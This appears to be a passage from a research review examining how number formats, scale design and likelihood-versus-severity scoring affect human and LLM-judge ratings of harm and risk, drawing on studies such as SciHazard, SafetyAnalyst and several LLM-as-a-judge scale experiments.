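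Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) studied members of the British public in a much larger project, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*. In one experiment, 700 people rated five risks of dying from the disease, ranging from 0.1% to 20%. Some saw percentages and others saw counts out of 1,000. They answered on an unnumbered slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", so it could not suggest a figure.

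What else people knew turned out to matter a great deal:

| Information with the risk | Effect of using counts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The number alone | Higher ratings at all five levels of risk |
| Typical risks for men of three ages | Higher ratings at the 1% level only |
| A description of a person who fitted the risk | No significant effect |
| A description of a person who mostly didn't fit the risk | No significant overall effect, but a difference at the 20% level |

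Even when people saw only the number, its format accounted for only about 4.5% of the variation in ratings. The descriptions had a much larger effect. When they conflicted with the numbers, people rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes above a 20% risk for a healthy man of 30, even though the second risk was 200 times larger. They may not have believed the 0.1% figure, which would be sensible, since an 85-year-old with two serious conditions is not at less risk than a healthy man of 30.

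Harm raters nearly always read a full description, such as a medical reply or case file. The null results from studies that described a person suggest that the wording of one number in that description will usually matter little. The psychiatrists and psychologists judging Mr. Jones did react to the wording, but they may have had little information besides the number.

The interviews for the same project also give reason to doubt that frequencies cause more alarm because people picture them. Half of the 14 people who discussed formats found frequencies hard to understand, and one said of "190 out of 1000" that "it's hard to imagine". Three said that frequencies made the risk seem higher. For counts out of 1,000, denominator neglect is the simpler explanation, because 12% becomes 120, a number ten times as large.

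Freeman and colleagues measured numeracy and found that it made no difference to the effect of format, as it should have if that neglect came from weak arithmetic. People with lower numeracy did see the risks as higher in general, especially the small ones. The lack of a difference in the format effect, like the behavior of the jelly-bean players who knew the odds, suggests that format affects how people feel about a number more than whether they understand it. Freeman and colleagues recommended using mainly percentages and adding a count out of 10,000 for balance, because the count gives an impression of higher risk.

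One small study found the opposite effect, with the risk seeming greater as a percentage than as a count. In *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format*, Misuraca, Faraci and Scaffidi Abbate (2022) gave 114 Italian undergraduates an adapted version of the Mr. Jones case and asked them to rate the risk from 1 to 7. The mean rating was 2.66 with a count and 3.26 with a percentage. The difference was concentrated among "fearful maximizers", people who examine many options because they are afraid of choosing wrongly.

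This is a weak counterexample. The paper reports the difference as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistic (F = 3.54) corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about .06. The wording is a bigger problem. Misuraca and colleagues began the percentage version with "Of every 100 patients similar to Mr. Rossi" and then gave the figure as 10%, so both groups read about 100 patients. If counts matter because they make readers think of a crowd of real people, both versions should have had that effect, and we would expect little or no difference between them.

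Work with jurors addresses a different question from these replications, though it is sometimes grouped with them. *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019) compared numerical estimates with ordered categories and with advice on managing the risk. In the study, 103 former jurors read about a defendant and an expert's testimony. The numerical version produced the lowest ratings of risk, but jurors overestimated the chance of reoffending in every version. They put it at roughly 40% to 62%, while the expert's estimate was 17% over seven years and 31% over ten. A second study, with 199 people, mostly undergraduates, found slightly smaller overestimates.

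So even when an expert states the risk as a number, lay readers may not adopt it. The defendant's felony charge may have influenced the jurors much as the old man's illnesses influenced Freeman and colleagues' respondents. A harm rater who reads "a 17% chance" and then chooses "high risk" may have understood the percentage but believed the actual risk was different.

### When counts make the arithmetic easier

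Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued for a different benefit in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. They argued that people reason better with "natural frequencies", the counts someone would collect by observing cases one after another, than with probabilities. Their best-known example is estimating how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her screening mammogram is positive.

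| | As probabilities | As natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Women with breast cancer | 1% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Positive tests among women with cancer | 80% | 8 of 10 |
| Positive tests among women without cancer | 9.6% | 95 of 990 |

With probabilities, the answer requires Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8%

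With natural frequencies, 8 women with cancer and 95 without it test positive. The answer is 8 out of 103, which is again 7.8%.

The counts make this easier because they already reflect how rare cancer is. The 8 and the 95 come from the same 1,000 women, so a reader can add them. Writing the percentages as "80 out of 100" and "9.6 out of 100" would not help, because they would refer to two separate groups of 100 women. A reader who combined them anyway would get 80 / 89.6, or 89%, which is more than ten times the correct figure.

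Across 15 problems of this kind, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found correct reasoning in 16% of answers when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined many such experiments and found 4% and 24%. The improvement is large, but most people still got the answer wrong.

A harm rater could face the same problem. If 1% of messages are harmful and a filter flags 80% of the harmful ones and 9.6% of the rest, a flagged message has a 7.8% chance of being harmful before anyone reads it. A rater who sees only the 80% figure may think that nearly everything in the queue is dangerous. Giving the rater counts from a single set of 1,000 messages should help.

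But if someone tells a rater that a drug harms 20% of patients, the rater has no numbers to combine, so writing "20 out of 100" doesn't simplify any calculation. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's results therefore give no reason to expect a more accurate rating. Slovic and colleagues' null result indicates that asking for a count doesn't stabilize answers either, since the answer options still swayed clinicians who judged frequencies. These clinicians had no table of 1,000 similar patients to count from, so they had to turn an impression into a number, as the others did.

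### Predictions for a single harm rating

The explanations lead to different predictions when a rater reads or gives a single number. The table assumes that the answer options cover the same range in every version.

| Explanation | Reading "20 out of 100" and not "20%" | Reading "200 out of 1,000" and not "20 out of 100" | Answering with a count out of 100 and not a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
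| Format only shifts the use of numbers | Same rating | Same rating | Possibly a different number, but the same order |
| Counts bring pictures to mind | Higher rating | Unclear, since 200 people are hard to picture | Lower number |
| Denominator neglect | Same rating | Higher rating | Same number |
| Natural frequencies ease calculation | Same rating | Same rating | Same number |

The Mr. Jones result supports the mental imagery explanation in the first of these comparisons. In the last, the clinicians' lower answers in frequency format also support it, as do some of those in the Scottish avalanche survey. Yamagishi's result favours denominator neglect in the middle comparison. Both effects could occur in the same rater, so a count out of 1,000 may seem worse than a percentage partly because it refers to people and partly because the number is bigger.

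All of these effects should be largest for items that give little besides a number. Readers of "This drug causes breathing problems in 5% of babies" have to picture a baby on their own, whereas "5 out of 100 babies" may bring one to mind. If the item already describes a newborn who stopped breathing after a feed, the rater can picture the baby in either format.

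## The view that risk, likelihood and severity are separate quantities

"How likely", "how bad" and "how risky" are different questions with different right answers, so a gap between a rater's answers to two of them need not be an error. For example, a rater might put a baby's chance of harm at 1%, grade the possible harm as fatal and give the chatbot's reply a 3 out of 7 for risk.

This view can't explain different answers to the same question. Both groups of young adults in Slovic and Monahan's study gave a probability of violence, so their very different averages can't both be right.

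### What a single score hides

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 cybersecurity professionals and five language models to score the same security scenarios for risk from 0 to 10. The models gave consistently lower scores, which Pinto and colleagues call underestimating the risk. But the lower scores could reflect lower estimates of the attacks' likelihood, lower estimates of the damage, or just lower numbers for the same estimates. Attack statistics might correct the first but wouldn't help with the other two. A single score doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the professionals were wrong instead.

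*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) suggests why even experts disagree about a single score. The benchmark tests AI systems on 2,400 dangerous questions from 12 fields, including chemistry, medicine and law. One answer may give complete instructions for something mildly dangerous, while another describes a terrible weapon too vaguely for anyone to build it. Experts who care most about whether the instructions work will rate the first answer as more harmful, while those who care most about the consequences will choose the second, even if both groups understand the answers perfectly.

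Their own score therefore combines several separate judgments:

score = hazard level × refusal switch × (executability + net-new risk) / 8

Each question has a hazard level from 1 to 5. Three language models assign it based on how strictly international rules control the substance or activity and how hostile the request is. The refusal switch is 0 if the AI system refuses and 1 if it answers. Executability, from 1 to 4, is how fully someone could carry out the instructions. Net-new risk, also from 1 to 4, is how hard the information would be to find elsewhere. If the question has a hazard level of 4, an answer rated 3 for executability and 2 for net-new risk scores 4 × 1 × (3 + 2)/8, or 2.5.

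These parts correspond only roughly to likelihood and severity. Executability is close to likelihood, since instructions with missing steps are less likely to lead to harm. The hazard level mostly reflects severity, but it also depends on intent, so a purely defensive question gets a 1 however deadly the substance is.

Still, a system with a lower average score overall can have a higher average on the questions it answers. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average score of the 31 systems in the study, 0.60, compared with 1.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But o3 refused 82% of the dangerous questions, and GPT-5.4 refused only 19%. When they did answer, o3 averaged 3.37 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.78. Someone who expects attackers to get around refusals might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4, although the averages for answered questions are less comparable because the two models answered different sets.

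### The same answers rated both ways

Li, Xiong and colleagues also compared overall and separate ratings directly. Three doctoral candidates from the relevant field rated each of 173 answers, averaging almost an hour and a half on each. They wrote out the plan the answer made possible, scored its executability and net-new risk, and then gave an overall harm rating from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Agreement between experts (Krippendorff's alpha) |
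|---|---|
| Overall harm | .568 |
| Net-new risk | .768 |
| Executability | .811 |
| Score calculated from the formula | .832 |

The experts agreed much more in their ratings of the parts than in their overall ratings. Haste probably doesn't explain the difference, because they gave the overall rating last, after studying the answer in detail.

The instructions are a more likely explanation for the difference in agreement. The rubric for executability describes each grade in a sentence, so that a 3 means the plan is mostly complete and any remaining gaps are not critical. The rubric for overall harm offers little more than "moderate harm" or "high harm", although the experts could also refer to OpenAI's safety guidelines. Some of the difference may therefore come from the better definitions, and an overall scale with equally detailed grades might have produced nearly as much agreement.

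The .832 for the formula is even harder to interpret, because all three experts' scores for an answer use the same hazard level. If hazard levels were spread evenly from 1 to 5 and two experts chose their executability and net-new risk ratings at random, those ratings wouldn't correlate, but the experts' calculated scores would correlate at about .65 because both multiply by the same hazard level. The 173 questions were all high-risk, so their hazard levels probably varied less than this and inflated the agreement less. Even so, the .832 isn't good evidence that combining the parts makes the experts' judgment more reliable.

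The same problem affects the test of the automatic version, in which a language model produces the ratings with the help of checklists and web searches. Li, Xiong and colleagues compared its scores with those they calculated by applying the formula to the experts' separate ratings. Agreement, measured with a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was .774 for the automatic version, .407 for the best rival method and .147 for the same model asked for an overall rating. But the other methods weren't designed to reproduce this formula, and the test didn't use the experts' own overall ratings.

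A comparison on executability alone is fairer. Agreement with the experts was .764 for the full method and .548 when the same model rated executability directly. Executability was a separate question in both cases, so the improvement came from the checklists and searches.

The researchers also changed critical values, such as temperatures, in the answers to 200 questions so that the procedures would no longer work. With the language model Qwen as the judge, the formula's scores fell by 27% on average and the overall ratings by less than 2%. Scores from DeepReject, a rival method that also rates parts separately, fell by 29%, but they also fell by 26% when the researchers only added irrelevant steps. Asking a judge about each part therefore doesn't ensure that its ratings reflect what matters in that part.

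### Learned weights and written rules

A developer who asks about likelihood and severity separately still has to decide how much each one counts. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyAnalyst*, tried to learn this from data. Their system, trained on the output of 2024 models such as GPT-4o, judges whether a chatbot should comply with a request. A language model lists the people whom compliance could affect and what might happen to them. It labels each effect as low, medium or high in likelihood, as minor, significant, substantial or major in extent, and as immediate or delayed. Each harmful effect then adds to the total:

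contribution = action weight × likelihood weight × extent weight × timing weight

Benefits are subtracted in the same way. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced the labels on 250 harmful and 250 benign requests. Low-likelihood effects and minor effects received weights near zero. The other three grades of extent received equal weights, so a "major" harm counts no more than a "significant" one. Among types of harmful action, defamation had the highest weight, above harm to children.

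Giving unlikely effects almost no weight makes practical sense, because a language model can think of an unlikely harm for almost any request. In one of the paper's examples, a question about what instigated the Rwandan genocide, the list includes a low chance of lasting emotional changes in the user. If such effects had much weight, a long enough list would make a history question look dangerous. But an unlikely catastrophe also gets almost no weight, even though it could dominate a calculation of expected harm.

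The fitted system classified requests better than existing filters. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms, was .81, while the others scored below .72. This doesn't show that its weights reflect how bad different harms are. Few people would say that defamation is worse than harm to children, and defamation may have a higher weight only because it better predicted the labels in this dataset. The labels were also overall verdicts of "harmful" or "benign", so the formula includes the unstated weighting behind those verdicts.

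Kempermann and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and the rules left much of the scoring to the judge, o3. For example, if likelihood and severity are both 5 on the 1–7 scales, one rule sets the safety score at 1 to 2 and another sets it at 2 to 3. No rule applies if likelihood, severity and safeguards are all 4.

The rules may also count a user's vulnerability more than once. When given a user profile, the judge rates likelihood and safeguards for that particular user, so the user's vulnerability can lower the safety score through either rating, even before the judge takes off the optional extra point. Severity is supposed to be "objective", even though losing $1,000 is worse for someone with no savings. The lower overall scores for highly vulnerable users don't show how much each rating and the deduction contributed.

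Using several scales makes it easy to confuse their directions, and both versions of the prompt contain this mistake. The version without a profile describes scores of 1–2 as "very dangerous" and 6–7 as "very good" on every scale. This is right for safeguards but backwards for likelihood and severity, where 7 is the worst score. The version with a profile reverses the descriptions, which makes them wrong for safeguards. Later instructions for each scale may have prevented confusion, but the difference makes the two versions harder to compare.

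Health and finance professionals wrote the user profiles and ranked 14 personal facts, such as income and age, by how much they mattered for safe advice. For each theme, another 100 people who regularly use chatbots ranked the facts they would be most likely to mention. No people took part in the scoring, and Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the judge against expert ratings, so a doctor might disagree with its likelihood scores, its severity scores or both.

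### Why multiplying grades is arbitrary

Multiplying likelihood by severity looks like a calculation of expected harm, but grades are only labels for an order. Suppose item A has a likelihood grade of 2 and a severity grade of 5, while item B has grades of 4 and 3. Which item is worse depends on how much each step is worth:

| What the grades 1 to 5 stand for | Item A | Item B | Worse item |
|---|---|---|---|
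| Likelihood and severity both 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 4 × 3 = 12 | B |
| Likelihood 1, 2, 3, 4, 5; severity 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 4 × 4 = 16 | A |
| Likelihood and severity both 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 8 × 4 = 32 | Neither |

The raters haven't changed their minds about either item. If severity runs from "mild" to "fatal", equal steps are hard to defend, because the step from severe to fatal is surely larger than the step from mild to moderate, but doubling the score at each step is also a guess.

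The SciHazard formula has the same difficulty. An answer with the lowest ratings for executability and net-new risk scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25 if the question is at the highest hazard level, while an answer with the highest ratings scores 1 × 8/8 = 1 if the question is at the lowest. By this measure, a nearly useless answer that repeats common knowledge about a terrible weapon is more harmful than complete, hard-to-find instructions for something mild. That ranking may be right, but the experts were not the ones who made it.

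Li, Xiong and colleagues give executability and net-new risk equal weight partly because real harm requires both. Instructions add little danger if anyone can already find them, or if they are new but too vague to use. This is a better argument for multiplying the two ratings than for adding them. Ratings of 4 and 1 have the same sum as ratings of 3 and 2, but multiplying gives the more balanced pair a higher score, 6 rather than 4.

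Adding the scores also requires choosing weights. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used a language model they had aligned with public ratings to score possible harms from AI in the media. The model scored severity and the number of people affected, each from 1 to 5. To judge a policy, they added the reductions in the two scores, with weights of 0.65 for severity and 0.35 for the number of people. A policy that reduces the number of people affected from most of society (5) to a small number (1) therefore earns 4 × 0.35 = 1.4, slightly more than the 1.3 for reducing severity by two points. Barnett and colleagues treat the weights as a matter of values and say that policy analysts could choose their own.

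### When severity affects the probability

Asking about likelihood and severity separately also works less well if raters can't judge one independently of the other. In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, Weber (1994) reviewed evidence from several areas of psychology and concluded that it is "too simplistic" to assume that people judge likelihood independently of how good or bad an outcome is.

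Some of the evidence comes from how people interpret probability words. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, attributed differences in interpretation partly to how severe and how common an event seemed. In one of their experiments, described in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people read that a doctor had used a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer, then estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. According to a survey, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same words as a higher probability for more severe events once researchers control for how common the events are.

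These readers may have been making a reasonable correction for politeness rather than showing a bias. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) proposed that people expect a doctor to soften bad news, so they take "possibly" to mean something more likely when the illness is serious. Fischer and Jungermann (1996) found that people gave lower probabilities for severe events, perhaps because serious illnesses tend to be rarer. These experiments also measure what people think a speaker meant, which may differ from their own estimate of the risk.

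Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided the problem by using pictures. Participants saw a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells representing apple trees and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. For some participants the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and for others they only tasted sour. Both groups saw the same grids, so they had the same correct answer.

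Estimates were higher for the poisonous apples in all three experiments of this kind. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 3 in each of the others. That is much smaller than the 32-point gap between young adults given different answer options. But the difference didn't clearly depend on how many trees were bad. In some grids fewer than 5% were, and a few points matter more at such low probabilities, since raising an estimate from 1% to 4% quadruples the expected harm.

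Harris and colleagues argue that people give higher estimates for the poisonous apples because underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it. If the farmer underestimates it, his daughter may die, whereas if he overestimates it, he may put up a fence he doesn't need. To test this explanation, the researchers told all participants that the apples were poisonous and varied whether the farmer could still act. Estimates were about 3 points higher when he was deciding whether to build a fence than when he had no options left. The researchers also ran two experiments about a bomb that was certain to fall, and estimates did not differ between a bomb falling on a city and one falling on empty fields.

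Harm raters are usually in the farmer's position, since their answers may decide whether a filter blocks a reply. A rater can sensibly raise the probability of a fatal harm to be safe if that number alone decides the outcome. But if a formula then multiplies the number by a high severity score, severity is counted twice. Asking for the likelihood before mentioning how the label will be used might reduce this double counting, though a rater who reads about a baby who stops breathing will still know how serious the harm could be.

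### Dread and unfamiliar risks

An overall risk rating can also depend on factors other than likelihood and severity. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed studies of how the public sees hazards. People rated a hazard as riskier the more they dreaded it, and they also thought differently about hazards that were new or poorly understood. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths quite closely.

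The public's risk ratings did not track yearly deaths, but ignorance doesn't fully explain this, because when researchers asked for yearly deaths, ordinary people gave estimates somewhat like the official ones. Their idea of "risk" apparently included other things, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. This is some of the best support for treating risk, likelihood and severity as separate quantities, because the same people judged the same hazards quite differently when the question changed.

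Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that dread can also lead people to give too little weight to probability. They cite an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of a $20 penalty or a short, painful electric shock. At the higher probability, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

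A rater who gives a high risk score to a vague answer about a pathogen may think that a possible epidemic deserves extra weight, which is a defensible value, or she may have stopped considering how unlikely the epidemic is. Asking her for the probability as well would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### When separate questions help

Separate questions are most useful when someone can check one of the answers. Hazard levels in SciHazard depend largely on official lists of controlled substances and activities. When experts applied the same rubric to 360 questions, they agreed with the language models 91% of the time and never differed by more than one level. Likelihood is harder to check, but researchers could compare likelihood ratings with what happens to patients. They have no similar way to check an overall risk score.

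Separate ratings also help when several people need them for different purposes. The developer of a children's app could give more weight to sexual content than a general chatbot company does, without asking anyone to rate the items again. With only an overall score, neither company could replace the original raters' priorities with its own.

Splitting risk into likelihood and severity changes much less if raters give only vague grades for each and one developer picks the formula that combines them. Three raters might previously have weighed likelihood against severity in three different ways, and the developer now chooses one weighting for all of them. This makes the scores more consistent, but if the weights are bad, the same error affects every score.

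A developer can check how much the ranking depends on the formula by trying several. An item with higher grades for both likelihood and severity will rank as worse under any sensible formula. Items A and B swap ranks because one is more likely and the other more severe. Someone has to decide how much extra likelihood makes up for two grades of severity, and rating the two items more carefully won't settle that.

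## Whether the numbers on the scale change an LLM judge's harm ratings

Most of the evidence that answer options shift ratings comes from human raters, and researchers disagree about whether LLM judges shift too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff concluded that most judges are reliable whatever scale they use. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* found that changing one feature of the scale moved about one text in five into a different category, for example from "moderately" to "extremely" toxic. Part of the apparent disagreement arises because the first result is mainly about average scores and the second about individual texts. Both studies also found that judges give higher toxicity ratings when the scale includes negative numbers.

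### Ten models on four scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten models with four scales and three prompt lengths to make 120 judges. Each judge rated 521 sentences for toxicity and another 501 for sentiment (how negative or positive a sentence is). Fifteen people rated each toxicity sentence and ten rated each sentiment sentence, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers converted the judges' scores to the same range.

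Across both tasks, a judge's average score differed from people's by 0.11 points, and only 7% of judges differed by more than 0.3. The judges agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .96 for toxicity and .97 for sentiment. The alpha among the people who rated toxicity was .68.

The 0.11 figure is a mean bias, so larger errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The average error on a single sentence was 0.49 points. That is still modest for a subject on which people disagree so much, but it is more relevant to anyone who needs the right label for a particular reply.

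| Scale | Sentiment: average bias, ignoring direction | Toxicity: average bias, ignoring direction | Sentiment: average error per sentence | Toxicity: average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The scale from −3 to 3 stands out only for toxicity. The average bias in those ratings is still 0.31 when overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, so nearly all the judges must have overestimated the sentences' toxicity.

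Changing the scale moved the toxicity bias by an average of 0.19 points across 180 comparisons between scales. The largest shift, for one model with one prompt, was 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. The average falls to 0.07 without the comparisons that involve the −3 to 3 scale. Those make up half of the 180, so their shifts must average about 0.3.

### What zero means

The scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3 both have seven options, so the judges must have been reacting to the numbers themselves. This is probably because toxicity has no opposite. A scale from −3 to 3 suits sentiment, which can be negative, neutral or positive. Toxicity starts at none, so a judge may take 0 to mean "none" when it is the midpoint, equivalent to 4 on the scale from 1 to 7.

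A judge that completely misread the scale this way would give a harmless sentence a 0, which converts to a 4, about three points too high. The average error per sentence was only 0.12 points higher than on the 1–7 scale, so this probably happened with no more than about one sentence in 20.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* reports a much larger effect. Five models, set to their lowest level of reasoning, rated 5,000 real comments from news sites. On scales that allowed decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of the comments in the top third when the scale had negative numbers, compared with 12% to 22% when it didn't. The prompt told the models to give comments with no toxicity the lowest score, but they still seemed to give them 0.

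Changing any one feature of the scale (its sign, its length or whether it allowed decimals) moved 29% to 40% of the comments into a different third. For sentiment, the figure was 8% to 10%. Some of this movement is unrelated to what the numbers mean, because models often score the same text differently on a second run and a three-point scale forces a good deal of rounding.

The studies differ on whether better instructions help. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the average toxicity bias fell from 0.21 with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest. Most of that improvement came from the −3 to 3 scale. Without it, the bias fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. In the other study, adding a rubric made almost no difference.

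The two studies' instructions differed, however. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt explained each value on the scale and gave example sentences with their scores. The other study's rubric mainly explained what counts as an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. If judges understand toxicity but misunderstand what a 0 means, the first kind of instruction should help more.

The judges may not be more sensitive to the scale's numbers than people are. People in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study used only the 1–7 scale, so the study can't show whether their ratings would also have risen on a scale from −3 to 3. They might well have, as German adults' ratings of their success in life did in the 1988 survey.

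### Why one study favours 0–5 and another favours finer scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found smaller errors on the finer scales, 0–1 and 0–100, than on the two seven-point scales (0.44 against 0.55 points, averaged over both tasks). In their grading-scale study, Li and colleagues found the best agreement with people on a 0–5 scale.

The finer scales probably reduce error mostly by limiting rounding, rather than by improving the judge's judgements. If people's average rating for a sentence is 3.4, a judge on the 1–7 scale has to answer 3 or 4, but a judge on the 0–100 scale can answer 40, which converts to exactly 3.4. If errors roughly follow a bell curve, rounding the 0–100 scores to whole points on the 1–7 scale would raise the average error from 0.33 to about 0.40 for sentiment and from 0.54 to about 0.59 for toxicity. The actual errors on the 1–7 scale were close to this, at 0.41 and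 0.61.

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which removes this advantage. They had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, including 25 from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about demographic groups. The table shows how well the models' average scores agreed with the students', as measured by the intraclass correlation.

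| Scale | All six benchmarks | ToxiGen | ToxiGen: average error as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | .853 | .862 | 13.0% |
| 0–10 | .805 | .832 | 14.7% |
| 0–100 | .840 | .834 | 15.2% |

The 0–5 scale ranks first in every column, but by small margins. With only 25 texts, a 95% confidence interval around the .862 for ToxiGen would run from roughly .7 to .94. The comparison between scales is somewhat more precise than that, because every scale was tested on the same texts. Li and colleagues also tested two of the models at four temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are. The 0–5 scale did best in five of the eight comparisons and the 0–100 scale in two, with one tie.

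The choice of model affected agreement with people more than the choice of scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement across all benchmarks was .816 for GPT-4o and .596 for Mistral 7B, a gap more than four times as large as the gap between the best and worst scales.

Toxicity was also one of the steadier tasks in this study. The average intraclass correlation between each model's own scores on the three scales was .949 for ToxiGen and .740 for MT-Bench, which tests the quality of chatbot answers. None of these scales has negative numbers, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity judges were also steady on the scales without them, so this result is compatible with the finding that toxicity is especially sensitive to the scale.

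The human raters in the two studies probably disagreed about toxicity to about the same extent, although one study describes toxicity as "objective-like" and the other as highly subjective. Li and colleagues report a reliability of .953 for the average of twelve people's ratings, which the standard formula converts to about .63 for one person. That is close to the alpha of .68 among Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters.

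Other differences between the studies make it hard to choose between their findings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used newer models that reason before they answer, while Li and colleagues turned reasoning off. The human baselines also differ. If people and judges both give higher ratings on a certain scale, their ratings will still agree well when both use that scale, but the shift will look like judge error when the judges are compared with people who used a 1–7 scale. Li and colleagues collected the ratings needed to check whether people's averages moved between scales, but they report consistency across scales only for the models.

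### Favoured numbers

A judge may also give certain numbers more often regardless of the text. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grade answers to maths, science, coding and other tasks on many scales, some deliberately unusual. The ratings measured quality, not harm, but they show this tendency clearly.

| Scale | Most common score | Share of answers with that score | The score converted to 0–100 |
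|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On the last scale, the judge usually went no higher than 7.0, although the stated maximum was 7.2, so the same answers looked much worse after conversion. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 caused little distortion because the judge often answered 2.0, which is close to the maximum.

Stronger models' scores generally changed less when the numbers on the scale changed. When Kim and colleagues compared a 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48, 13% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than a tenth of the range, versus 99% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. But among three Qwen3 models, the smallest was the most consistent. The language of the instructions also affected consistency. When GPT-5-mini rated answers to difficult user requests, 29% of its scores moved by more than a tenth of the range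 with English instructions, and 54% did with Korean ones.

Telling GPT-5-mini to give an excellent answer the stated maximum cut the share of maths scores that moved by more than a tenth of the range from 65% to 3% on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2. For the difficult user requests, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. Harm ratings are probably more like the second case, because they have no answer key. Harmless texts are also common, so an instruction about the lowest score may help a harm judge more than one about the highest.

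Small models are also biased towards particular scores on ordinary scales, which are more likely to be used for harm ratings than a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had models rate summaries of news articles on a five-point scale that shifted up in steps from 0–4 to 3–7. On the 2–6 version, two Llama models tended to answer 4 and two Qwen models tended to answer 2.

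This affected the order of the summaries as well as the level of the scores. For the larger Llama model, the rank correlation with people's ratings of coherence was .43 on the 3–7 scale and .26 on the 2–6 scale. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 can't rank the texts. So answer options may change how weak judges order texts, even when the scales have the same number of options.

If judges favour particular digits, replacing the digits should help. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends letters or Roman numerals as labels for the grades. Another approach is to correct the scores afterwards. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the judge's probability for each score by a ratio:

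weight for a score = how often the score should occur / how often the judge tends to give it

If 10% of texts deserve a 4 but the judge tends to give a 4 to 40%, the weight for a 4 is 10/40, or 0.25. The numerator has to come from human ratings, so people still need to label a sample.

According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several studies have found that LLM judges avoid the ends of the scale and give mostly middle scores. Not every judge does this, since GPT-5-mini gave most of the answers the top score on the 0–5 scale. The tendency also can't explain the trouble with the −3 to 3 scale, because its midpoint is in the same position as on the 1–7 scale.

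### A preference for one end of the scale

Models might also have a more general habit of answering high or low whatever the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) looked for this habit by giving 56 language models a 300-item personality questionnaire. Some items describe a trait and others its opposite, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with the first tend to disagree with the second, but models that agreed with one kind of item tended to agree with the other kind too.

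Meyer and colleagues measured the habit by averaging the two kinds of item:

response bias = (average answer to "worry" items + average answer to "calm" items) / 2 − midpoint of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has a response bias of +1, and its answers give no reason to call it anxious or calm. This bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. It was weaker in commercial models than in open ones but didn't disappear.

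Personality questionnaires are very different from harm ratings, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results hint at the same habit in both. They report that each model tended to err in the same direction when rating toxicity and sentiment. A strict judge should give higher toxicity scores and lower sentiment scores, because a low sentiment score means a negative sentence. Models that score both too high or both too low seem to prefer one end of the scale. The evidence is thin, since the sentiment biases averaged only 0.07 points.

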